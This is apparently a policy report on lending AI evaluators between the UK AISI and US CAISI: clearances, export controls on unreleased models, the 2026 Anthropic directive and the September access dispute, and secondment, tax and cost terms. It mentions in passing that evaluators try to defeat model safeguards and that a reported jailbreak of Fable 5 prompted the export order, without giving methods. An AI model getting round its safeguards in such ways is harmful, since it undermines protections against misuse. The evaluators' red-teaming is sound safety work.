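2. AISI's security staff confirm the person's identity, nationality, clearance level and expiry date. If the person has no clearance, the published British targets add 25 days for a Security Check or 95 for Developed Vetting.
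3. The British government sends a visit request with a formal assurance about the clearance, normally through its embassy in Washington. An evaluator cannot simply carry a letter from their manager.
4. The host's security office checks that the British level is high enough and that the purpose justifies access.
5. Officials who control the information decide whether the United States may release it to Britain. This can be quick if they have already approved that type of material, and has no obvious limit if they have not.
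6. The host approves the visit, tells the embassy and briefs the evaluator's American colleagues on what they may share.

If NIST's security office required 14 days' notice, as the US Army does, the request alone would use up the whole period for a short-notice loan. A clearance also does not replace permission to enter the building, so NIST's notice period for guests would still apply.

An American going to London would follow the same procedure in reverse, with the US government certifying the clearance to Britain. They would also need to meet the baseline standard, which applies to anyone with access to British government assets, including temporary staff. The employing authority is responsible for that check, but it isn't clear whether that means NIST or AISI in a secondment. AISI could save time by agreeing beforehand to accept NIST's written confirmation of the employment history and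 criminal record check.

Certification works best for repeat visits. In the defence system, one request can cover recurring visits over an agreed period. If the Commerce Department accepted the same arrangement, Britain could certify a few AISI evaluators once a year and CAISI could call on any of them. The fifth step would still be needed for each new kind of information.

### Clearance, need to know and consent to release

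A clearance means that a government trusts someone with classified information up to a certain level. To see a particular item, the person must also need it for their work, a requirement known as "need to know". For example, a CAISI biologist with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read reports on foreign submarines.

Releasing information to a foreign reader also requires consent. The agency that produced the information, which officials call the originator, usually controls whether another government may see it. CAISI may therefore hold a document that it has no authority to share.

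Suppose an AISI cyber specialist with Developed Vetting is working at NIST, and Britain has certified their clearance up to Top Secret. The team is testing whether a new model could break into the control systems of a power station. CAISI has a Secret report from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, on how a hostile state attacked a similar system. The specialist has a high enough clearance and needs the report to design a realistic test, but the NSA has marked it as not releasable to foreign nationals.

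More vetting would not help the specialist. CAISI has to ask the NSA for permission to share the report with them, or for a version without the restricted details. Alternatively, it could have an American colleague read the report and design that part of the test, but the colleague must be careful because explaining the design too fully could disclose the report's contents.

An originator has fair reasons to be strict, since it may be protecting a human source or another country's secret. It is also little affected if the test is worse. CAISI would do better to ask about likely topics in advance than to seek permission from several agencies during a crisis.

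### Two evaluators

Two hypothetical AISI employees with the same job illustrate the effect of these rules. One is a British citizen who has lived in the UK all her life and has a current Security Check. The other is a Brazilian citizen who moved to London eight months ago and has passed the baseline check but has no British clearance. CAISI wants to borrow each of them to test a model's hacking ability.

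| Step | British evaluator with a Security Check | Brazilian evaluator, eight months in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work at AISI | Can do it, including work with SECRET material she needs | Can do it at OFFICIAL level |
| Unclassified testing at CAISI | Needs no clearance, but must meet the entry rules | Needs no clearance, but must meet the entry rules |
| A certificate from Britain | Available, probably up to Secret | **Stopped:** Britain has no clearance to certify |
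| American Secret material | **May be stopped:** the originator must agree to release it to Britain | **Stopped**, unless CAISI obtains limited access for him |
| American Top Secret material | **Stopped:** she would need Developed Vetting first | **Stopped** |
| Compartmented intelligence | **Stopped:** needs higher vetting and separate approval | **Stopped** |

The British evaluator's Security Check allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET in the UK. It would be a weak basis for access in Washington, where officials would expect Developed Vetting for a Top Secret visit. If she applied on the day CAISI asked for her, and vetting took the published target of 95 days, most crises would be over long before she was cleared.

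Her more likely problem is that the US may not have agreed to share the material with Britain. If CAISI's Secret material is already marked for release to Britain, she could read it once the two governments had processed her certificate. If it is marked for Americans only, her certificate won't give her access, but she could still do all the unclassified work and leave the rest to her colleagues.

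Under the usual practice, the Brazilian evaluator would wait more than two years before he had lived in the UK long enough for a Counter-Terrorist Check, and more than four for a Security Check, however complete his paperwork. The department could make an exception, especially if Brazil could supply reliable records, but it would have to accept more uncertainty about his past.

US secrecy rules would still treat a Brazilian employee of the British government as Brazilian. Any limited access he received could cover only information that the US may release to Brazil, and investigators would have to cover ten years he spent mostly outside both the UK and the US. Material that a US agency had approved for the British government might also need separate consent before he could see it.

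The clearance rules treat the two testers alike for unclassified work. NIST's security office could still reach different decisions about them, because it would consider each person's country of citizenship, birth and residence. But if the Brazilian were the better tester and the task were wholly unclassified, his lack of a clearance would be a bad reason to send someone else.

### Work that needs no clearance

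Judging by the institutes' public record, much of their evaluation work appears to be unclassified. Their joint findings on Kimi K3, for example, were based on a public benchmark and a simulated network. The institutes may also have done classified work, but the main tests are very unlikely to have depended on it.

An evaluator would not normally need a clearance to install test software, run a model on public or invented tasks, write new tasks from published research, look for ways around a model's safeguards, or check whether the results are statistically sound. All of this work can be restricted to protect a company's secrets, but those secrets are not classified merely because they are valuable, and permission to see them comes mainly from the company.

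Clearance becomes necessary when the test relies on something the government is keeping secret. Evaluators might want to compare a model's attack with the methods of a foreign intelligence service, try it on a copy of a military network, or ask whether its answer matches a real weapon. The subject therefore matters a great deal:

- **Hacking** is the easiest to test without a clearance, because evaluators can build realistic targets from commercial software and known flaws.
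- **Biology** is mixed. Much of the research on dangerous organisms is public, but governments' knowledge of past weapons programmes and current threats may not be.
- **Nuclear weapons** are the hardest. American law treats most information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so an evaluator might need special authorisation just to judge whether an answer is right.

Another invented example is a ten-day hacking task. A company tells CAISI that its new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. The British evaluator spends two days setting up the tests, four running the model against simulated plants, and two trying to defeat its safeguards. The evaluator needs no clearance for this work if the simulated plants use commercial equipment, but probably would need one for the ninth day, when the team compares the model with what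 hostile states can already do, and the tenth, when it decides which real plants are most exposed.

Someone without a clearance could therefore do about 80% of this task, measured by time. That is a rough estimate for a favourable case, and it understates the importance of the other 20%. A minister deciding whether to warn water companies would care most about the last two days. The borrowed evaluator could tell CAISI how well the model attacks the plants, but cleared Americans would have to judge how much that changes the existing threat.

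Results can also become classified during the task. If the tests reveal a serious weakness in a government system, American officials may classify the finding, even though the evaluator produced it on an unclassified computer. The evaluator might then lose access to later drafts and be unable to take their own notes back to London. CAISI and AISI could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before the first test, which kinds of result would be classified and which the evaluator could take home.

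## Whether a lent evaluator may use unreleased models

To use an unreleased model, a lent evaluator also needs the consent of the company that built it, and sometimes an American export licence. In 2026 the US government interrupted foreign access to new models twice, first with a legal order in June and then with an informal request in September.

### What the companies have agreed to

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to a Reuters report of 12 October 2026 in The Indian Express. A company can therefore refuse access, delay it, or choose which version to hand over.

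The agreements do not appear to be public, but companies and ministers have described some of what AISI receives. AISI has acknowledged receiving non-public tools and safeguard details. Anthropic has also given government researchers its systems at several stages of development and in configurations that customers could not use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Parallel Parliament). None of this shows which people inside an institute may use a model.

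It is unclear whether a secondee counts as the host's staff. They arguably do, since they take daily direction from the host, work on its systems, and could sign the same confidentiality undertaking as everyone else. But they are employed by another government, which may expect to hear what they learned. Commercial confidentiality agreements often limit access to the recipient's employees and approved contractors, and a secondee might be neither. A careful host would ask the company about each secondee by name.

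The 2024 memorandum does not settle whether a lent evaluator may use unreleased models, because the institutes share information under it only within the limits of national laws, regulations and contracts. Suppose OpenAI gives CAISI a model under an agreement that covers only CAISI. If a CAISI employee then lets a British secondee test the model, CAISI has arguably shared it with another government's official without permission, and the secondee's sponsor at NIST might be held responsible.

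Consent should be easiest to get when the company has already given the same model to both institutes. Even then, the versions may differ, for instance if only the host's version has some safeguards removed. Companies could avoid most of these problems by adding a sentence to their agreements with both institutes saying that people on loan from the other institute count as staff once they have signed the host's confidentiality terms.

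### Deemed exports

American export law can restrict what a foreigner sees even inside the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export". If a NIST scientist in Maryland shows controlled source code to a British evaluator, the law treats that as an export to Britain.

The destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For the Brazilian evaluator in the clearance example, that would normally still be Brazil. According to the Department of Commerce, the rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, or certain protected people such as refugees. A British evaluator with a green card would be exempt.

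A similar rule applies outside the United States. If AISI lawfully held controlled American source code in London and showed it to the Brazilian, that would be a deemed re-export to Brazil. Lending someone a password does not avoid the rules either, because using a password to release controlled technology requires the same authorisation as handing the technology over directly.

Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on how the regulations classify the item, which country it is going to, and what the recipient will use it for, so each export needs its own assessment. The classification of AI models is unsettled. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and it does not enforce it.

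#### Using a model and receiving a copy

An evaluator usually sends a model questions and reads its answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Receiving the weights is very different, because it would let the evaluator run a copy elsewhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the difference matters in law. The table applies its reasoning and the Commerce Department's definitions to what an evaluator might receive.

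| What a foreign evaluator in the US receives | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably a release of technology, so a deemed export if the weights are controlled |
| Source code, which programmers can read | A deemed export if the code is controlled |
| Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs | Not a deemed export |
| Answers to questions sent over the internet | Not an export under long-standing guidance, but an export under the government's June 2026 order |
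| An engineer's spoken explanation of a safeguard | Possibly a deemed export, because "technology" includes spoken information |

The long-standing guidance comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. It also mentions a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

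The best argument on the other side is that remote access could give away much of what makes a model valuable through distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers to an enormous number of questions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information necessary to build a controlled item. Harvard Law Review finds neither argument a good fit for an order that covers a whole model. The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

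The narrower reading seems stronger, but that would do little to help a host whose evaluator is waiting to start, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably comply first and let the courts decide which reading is right.

### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only vetted organisations could use it. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

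Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

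#### Legal basis and stated reasons

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter.

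The government's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the warning came from an Amazon researcher, whose findings Amazon's chief executive passed on to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global).

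Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the evidence was thin. The company described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process grounded in technical facts. It had a commercial interest in that argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

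The legal objections were stronger. BIS had often sent "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is a weak basis for excluding a British civil servant. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler held that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which does not answer the question about public notice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

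#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the restriction. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control for four more days.

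On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models.

The UK did not get an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban, and British newspapers and officials disagree about whether it sought one. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, relays a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government lobbied for an exemption and that a source close to Trump put the odds at "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman denied that Britain had made such a request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary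 of American coverage. In the same summary, a US official dismisses exceptions, even for G7 allies, as completely illogical.

#### Government testers

No account of the 12 June letter mentions an exemption for government testers. American officials were not foreign persons, so the letter did not bar them from using the models inside the United States, but Anthropic's shutdown affected some of them anyway. Nextgov reports that it affected the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos.

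The US government probably kept access to Fable 5 during the export controls. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Kessler had said that CAISI, not BIS, was responsible for assessing models. These statements suggest that CAISI could still test Fable 5, but neither official confirmed it.

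#### What it would have meant for two lent evaluators

No loan is known to have been under way in June, so what follows is inference from the letters.

A British evaluator seconded to CAISI would have lost access to the model on 12 June, despite being in Maryland and working for the US government. Anthropic, not CAISI, would have had to apply for a licence. If American colleagues still had the model, the Briton could have written test questions for them. But reading the model's answers might have counted as indirect access, so CAISI's lawyers would probably have kept the Briton away from the results.

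The 26 June letter might not have helped a British secondee, because it is unclear whether CAISI was on the approved list, and the secondee would still have been AISI's employee rather than one of CAISI's "foreign national employees". On a literal reading, the secondee would have had to wait until 30 June for both models. A Briton with a green card would not have been a foreign person, and could have continued working wherever CAISI's own staff could.

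An American seconded to AISI in London would also have lost access. Anthropic's public statement described a ban on foreign nationals, but the letter also covered exports to every destination outside the United States, and the regulations' definition of a foreign person includes foreign organisations. Nobody was therefore allowed to use AISI's account, whatever their nationality.

After 26 June, if CAISI was on the list, the American could have argued that they were still a CAISI employee. That would have been a weak basis for using Mythos 5 on AISI's work, because AISI would have received the results. Flying home would have removed the export problem but interrupted the loan.

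Mythos 5 was unavailable to almost everyone for 14 days. If CAISI had asked on 12 June for a British specialist to test it, the whole period for a short-notice loan would have passed before Lutnick first eased the rules.

### The September request

British access became a problem again, this time without an export order, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing. According to a letter AISI later published, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The company did not publicly explain why, so the decision may have been its own.

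On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico's sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard.

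The administration wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies' nationality is a fair reason for the US to want to review their models first, especially models that can break into computer systems. The claim about existing policy is harder to reconcile with what happened in June, when AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before release, although the Americans may have finished their own review earlier. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

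The main objection is practical, because AISI's findings are most useful while a company can still change its safeguards, and a review in Washington uses up some of that time. The British government played down the dispute but said that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Another objection is that US policy is unpredictable. After the June controls, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued that Washington's volatile approach was undercutting global work on AI safety.

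#### The same two evaluators in September

The effects on a loan are again inference, and they are less certain because nobody has published the request.

No new export rule would have applied to the British evaluator at CAISI. As reported, the request was about sharing models with AISI and did not mention British citizens working inside an American agency. CAISI could have asked the companies to let the evaluator join the US review, but it would more likely have given the evaluator other work until the review finished. The request was meant to ensure that the review was complete before partners saw the models, and the evaluator was still an AISI employee. If CAISI did let the evaluator take part, it would have wanted a written promise not to report back to London until the review was over.

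The American at AISI would have had no early model to test, because the request applied to the institute that received the models, regardless of who worked there. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, AISI could presumably use it like any other customer, so the American could have worked on it, but not on the special configurations that companies give to government testers. CAISI could not safely have sent its login details to London, because its agreement with the company might not allow that.

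A loan would have been least useful in the days before a release, when a host most wanted one. CAISI had more to gain from a loan in September than its British counterpart, because a British specialist could at least have helped it design tests on unrestricted models.

#### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI unreleased models. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

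The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that AISI was testing new models again, but it does not show that its access had fully returned to normal, because Narayan did not list all the models and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Google. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

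Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could protect secondees from a repeat of what happened in June or September if it expressly covered them. The company would still have to consent, because neither government can promise a model it does not own.

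## Employment terms during a loan

The home institute still employs a lent evaluator, even if a company agrees to treat the evaluator as one of the host's staff. A secondment agreement sets out how the two institutes share an employer's responsibilities. Britain has a standard form for this, but NIST probably could not sign it without changes.

The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement* combines guidance for managers with two templates. The outward template is for civil servants who join another organisation, so it would suit an AISI evaluator going to CAISI. The inward template is for people who come to work in a department. The home organisation, the host and the secondee should all sign the agreement before the loan begins.

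### The main clauses

The last column of this table is an inference from ordinary employment law.

| Clause | Usual British term | If the agreement leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The home institute; the loan ends if that employment ends | The home contract continues, but a court might find that the host had also become an employer |
| Daily direction | A named manager at the host | The home institute can still give instructions, so the evaluator may have two bosses |
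| Pay | The home institute pays and the host reimburses it | The home institute pays and has no clear claim on the host |
| Length | A fixed end date, normally within two years | The home institute can probably recall the person at any time |
| Early ending | Either institute gives about a month's notice | Either institute can probably stop the loan at once |
| Return | The same grade, and the same location where possible | The person still has an employer, but no clear right to their old post |

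According to the guidance, the Civil Service nationality rules do not apply to a secondee who remains another organisation's employee. An American evaluator from CAISI would therefore probably be exempt if the agreement's employer clause made clear who employed them. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025), however, requires all inward secondees to meet the nationality rules.

The inward template bars the secondee from working for their home employer during the loan, apart from any listed exceptions. A CAISI evaluator who came to London for a joint test would be doing some work for both institutes, so the agreement should list the work for CAISI as an exception.

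The British pay clause could conflict with American law. Under the inward template, a department reimburses only basic salary, pension contributions and expenses. But if the State Department relies on reimbursement to approve a loan under section 1451 of the U.S. Code, the host must repay the employee's full compensation, travel expenses and allowances. AISI would have to widen the clause or ask for a national-interest finding instead.

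The secondee cannot end the loan early under the Civil Service templates. An evaluator who was unhappy in Maryland would have to persuade one of the institutes to give notice, or resign from AISI. The Welsh Government lets the secondee give notice too, which seems fairer. Its four-week notice period would take up most of a six-week loan, so short loans should have a shorter notice period.

Under the right to return, a department promises to do its best to find the employee a post at the same grade and location, but does not guarantee one. If no post is available, the employee joins the department's surplus staff. The Welsh Government normally holds a secondee's role open for at least 12 months. AISI could offer the same, which would reassure staff after the break-up of its former department.

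#### What NIST could not easily sign

The outward template requires the host to cover, without limit, all losses from anything the secondee does. US agencies generally cannot make such open-ended promises, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. The template also applies English law and gives the English courts exclusive jurisdiction, which a US agency is unlikely to accept. Two governments would more naturally agree to settle disputes by consultation.

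The inward template has a similar problem. Under it, the home employer buys insurance against harm to or by the secondee, but the US government usually bears its own losses instead of insuring against them. AISI and CAISI would do better to write one short agreement for loans in both directions than to adapt the British form each time.

### Employment protection

No court appears to have ruled on a loan like this, so the evaluator's rights have to be worked out from general employment law. The home country's law still protects them in most respects, and the host country's law adds some protection.

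**Dismissal.** The host can end the loan, but only the home institute can dismiss the evaluator. British law on unfair dismissal would probably still protect an AISI employee in Maryland, because courts consider how strongly a job is connected with Britain. In *Duncombe* (2011), the UK Supreme Court extended the protection to teachers the British government employed in schools elsewhere in Europe. An evaluator due back in London after six months would have at least as strong a case.

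An American on loan to London remains a NIST employee and keeps US civil service protections. If NIST dismissed a career employee during the loan, they could normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases from federal staff.

**Working time.** Britain's Working Time Regulations limit most workers to an average of 48 hours a week unless they opt out. The regulations may well not apply to work in Maryland, so the outward template requires the host to promise to respect them. If CAISI refused to apply foreign regulations, the agreement could state a maximum number of hours instead. The British limit should protect an American working at AISI. Because the limit is an average, normally over 17 weeks, an intense ten-day test would rarely push someone over it.

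An AISI evaluator on loan to NIST in Maryland could probably bring a discrimination claim against AISI under Britain's Equality Act if the job's connection with Britain was strong enough. They might also have a claim against NIST, because an American agency can count as a joint employer of someone whose work it controls. The Equality Act covers workers whom one organisation supplies to another, so it should protect an American on loan in London from discrimination by AISI. US civil rights law also protects American citizens whom NIST sends abroad, but its provisions for federal staff exclude non-citizens working outside the United States.

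British practice varies on who provides benefits for injury at work. The Civil Service guidance says that the home department provides them if the secondee stays in its pension scheme, while the Welsh Government expects the host to do so. The loan agreement should therefore name the provider. An American secondee remains covered by the Federal Employees' Compensation Act, which applies to work injuries abroad as well as at home. Neither country's injury scheme covers ordinary illness, so a British evaluator in Maryland would also need health insurance.

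If a British evaluator damaged someone's computer system while working for CAISI, the victim would probably have to sue the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers people who act for an agency temporarily, even without pay. It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so someone harmed by an American evaluator in London would probably seek compensation from AISI. The agreement should specify which institute handles claims and pays any compensation.

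### Tax

Article 19 of the UK–US tax treaty (*2001 UK USA Double Taxation Convention as amended by the 2002 protocol*, 2001) normally makes a government salary taxable only in the country that pays it. An AISI evaluator in Maryland would therefore keep paying British income tax on that salary and owe none to the United States.

As an exception, the host country alone taxes the salary if the person works there, is resident there for tax, and either is one of its nationals or did not become resident solely to do the job. This could affect a CAISI evaluator with dual British and American nationality who became resident in the UK.

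It is also unclear whether the main rule covers a secondment, because it applies to pay for services "rendered to that State", meaning the state that pays. AISI would be paying, but the evaluator would be working under CAISI's direction. The British government could reasonably argue that lending an expert to an ally is British government work. American tax officials might disagree, so it would be sensible to get advice before the first loan.

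If Article 19 did not apply, Article 14 could still exempt the evaluator from US tax. It requires that:

- the person spends no more than 183 days in the host country in any twelve-month period that begins or ends in the tax year;
- an employer who is not resident in the host country pays the salary, or someone pays it on that employer's behalf;
- no permanent business base of the employer in the host country bears the cost.

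A six-month loan comes very close to that limit. In a non-leap year, a loan from 1 January to 30 June lasts 181 days, but one from 1 July to 31 December lasts 184. Earlier visits count too, so an evaluator who had already spent a week at NIST could exceed the limit even on the shorter loan. If CAISI provided full reimbursement, tax officials might also ask whether it had become the real employer.

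Article 19 of the treaty text published by the U.S. Treasury (2001) does not protect American citizens or green card holders from US tax. NIST could admit an American AISI employee to its buildings more easily than a British colleague, but the United States could tax the American's AISI salary. Tax credits should prevent most double taxation, but the agreement should still specify who pays for tax advice and any unexpected bill.

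### Social security

The UK and the US both charge workers and employers social security contributions, which the UK calls National Insurance. The Social Security Administration's *U.S.-U.K. Social Security Agreement* (1984) is intended to stop both countries from charging contributions on the same work.

A British or American national who works for their own government in the other country stays in their own country's social security system, with no time limit. A second rule covers people of any nationality whose employer sends them across the Atlantic for an expected five years or less, provided they were already in the sending country's system. The Brazilian evaluator in the clearance example could not use the first rule, but the second would keep him in British National Insurance.

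The second rule requires a genuine job in the home country. According to the Social Security Administration's *Exceptions to the General Coverage Rule for Employment* (1996), that job must exist before the transfer. AISI therefore could not use this rule if it recruited someone in Boston and sent them straight to CAISI.

British nationals who work in the UK for the US government come under the British social security system, according to the Social Security Administration's leaflet *Agreement Between The United States And The United Kingdom*. This includes a British national on NIST's staff who comes to London. The two governments can agree exceptions for particular people, so NIST should ask for one if it wants to keep such an employee in the American system.

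A certificate of coverage proves the exemption. AISI would apply for one from HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which accepts applications online. According to the Social Security Administration's *Totalization Agreement with United Kingdom*, the application must include the worker's citizenship, the place and date they were hired, both employers' addresses, and the expected dates of departure and return. AISI could collect everything except the travel dates in advance. The certificate also exempts the worker from the US Medicare tax, but does not provide medical cover.

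### Outside pay, secrecy and ownership

Some rules apply to a secondee automatically, while others apply only if the agreement includes them.

| Rule | AISI evaluator at CAISI | CAISI evaluator at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on outside pay for federal work | Probably does not apply if NIST pays no salary | Applies |
| US limits on payments from foreign governments | Do not apply | Apply |
| UK Civil Service Code | Applies | Write it in |
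| UK Official Secrets Acts | Apply | Apply, according to British guidance; the template repeats the duty |
| US espionage laws | Apply | Apply |
| US Trade Secrets Act | May not apply; write in a confidentiality duty | Applies |
| Ownership of code and papers | Write it in | Write it in |

#### Outside pay

Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibits federal employees from "being paid by someone other than the United States" for their official duties, in the words of the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 209* (2004). The statute's text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 209*, also makes it an offence for organisations to make such payments.

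This rule exempts unpaid government workers, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *§209 Salary of Government Officials and Employees Payable Only by United States*. A British evaluator at CAISI could still appear to breach it, since AISI would be paying them to work for a federal agency. The agreement should therefore record that the evaluator holds no federal post and draws no federal salary.

The ban clearly applies to an American whom NIST sends to London. AISI may reimburse the US government for the loan, but it should not top up the evaluator's salary unless a law, such as NIST's own provision on foreign positions, allows it. Separately, the Foreign Gifts and Decorations Act allows an employee, with NIST's permission, to accept travel and lodging from a foreign government if they are entirely outside the United States. AISI could therefore pay for a hotel in London under this Act, but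 not a flight from Washington.

British rules are similar. The Welsh Government says civil servants on secondment should not receive salary, awards or other benefits from the host. If AISI followed the same policy, NIST should pay only the evaluator's actual expenses.

#### Secrecy

The Official Secrets Acts still apply to a British evaluator in Maryland. The Civil Service guidance says they also cover people seconded into the British civil service, and the inward template adds the department's confidentiality rules. These duties can continue after the loan. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can also apply after the loan, and may restrict a CAISI evaluator who wants to join an AI company soon after working at AISI.

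The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to disclose companies' confidential information without authority, but unlike American espionage laws, it mainly covers federal officers and employees. A British secondee might not count as a federal employee, so CAISI should have them sign a confidentiality agreement before they see an unreleased model.

The British templates also bar the home organisation from requiring the secondee to reveal the host's confidential information, and bar the host from asking for the home organisation's. Under these terms, AISI could not have ordered a British evaluator at CAISI to report confidential information back during the US review of September 2026. If the evaluator could not manage a conflict of interest between the two institutes, either could have ended the loan immediately.

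#### Code and papers

A loan agreement without a clause on ownership could leave the institutes unsure who may publish a new test. The Crown owns the copyright in work that its employees produce as part of their duties, but work that US federal employees produce as part of theirs has no copyright in the US. If an AISI evaluator wrote half of a CAISI test and an American colleague wrote the rest, different rules could apply to the two halves.

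The outward template gives the host any intellectual property from the secondee's work, and suggests a licence if the home department wants to use it. AISI would want that licence for test software, because without it its evaluator might be unable to use their own code after returning to London. The agreement should also specify who approves papers and how long they have to decide.

### The cost of a six-month loan

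Suppose AISI lends CAISI a cyber specialist from 1 January to 30 June. The specialist is at Level 5 on the pay scale in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert still online in August 2026, and earns £110,000 a year, made up of £61,620 in base salary and £48,380 in technical allowance. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the specialist's pension.

| Cost | Six months | Basis | Who would probably bear it |
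|---|---:|---|---|
| Salary and technical allowance | £55,000 | Published scale | AISI |
| Employer's pension contribution | £8,926 | Published rate | AISI |
| Employer's National Insurance | £7,875 | 15% of pay above £5,000 a year | AISI |
| Furnished flat | £14,400 | Assumes £2,400 a month | AISI, or CAISI through a NIST allowance |
| Food and local travel | £7,240 | Assumes £40 a day | AISI, or CAISI through a NIST allowance |
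| Flights, visa and fees | £1,500 | Assumption | AISI |
| Health insurance | £1,200 | Assumes £200 a month | AISI |
| **Total** | **£96,141** | | |

AISI would pay the first three items even if the specialist stayed in London, so the extra spending is about £24,000. AISI would also lose six months of the specialist's work. The table leaves out the desk, computer and supervisor's time that CAISI would need to provide.

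If CAISI reimbursed everything, as the British template often assumes, it would owe about $128,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. That is 1.3% of CAISI's annual allocation and 0.15% of AISI's annual funding. British guidance also adds VAT, a sales tax, to reimbursed salary costs. At the standard 20% rate, this would add £14,360, if VAT applied to a US government host at all. NIST might also have trouble finding legal authority to repay a British salary. The guidance lets departments waive reimbursement when a loan is very short or brings a significant benefit, and AISI would have good reason to do so here.

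AISI should confirm in writing that the technical allowance continues. The guidance warns that secondees may lose non-contractual allowances, and the template has an option to remove allowances tied to a department or role. AISI describes the technical allowance as part of total salary, so it would probably continue. If it stopped, this specialist would lose £24,190 over six months, or 44% of their pay.

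### What the institutes could settle once

AISI and CAISI could agree most of these terms before either needed to borrow anyone:

- the home institute stays the employer and pays the salary;
- the host directs the work, within an agreed limit on hours;
- one institute handles injury cover and claims by other people, depending on the direction of the loan;
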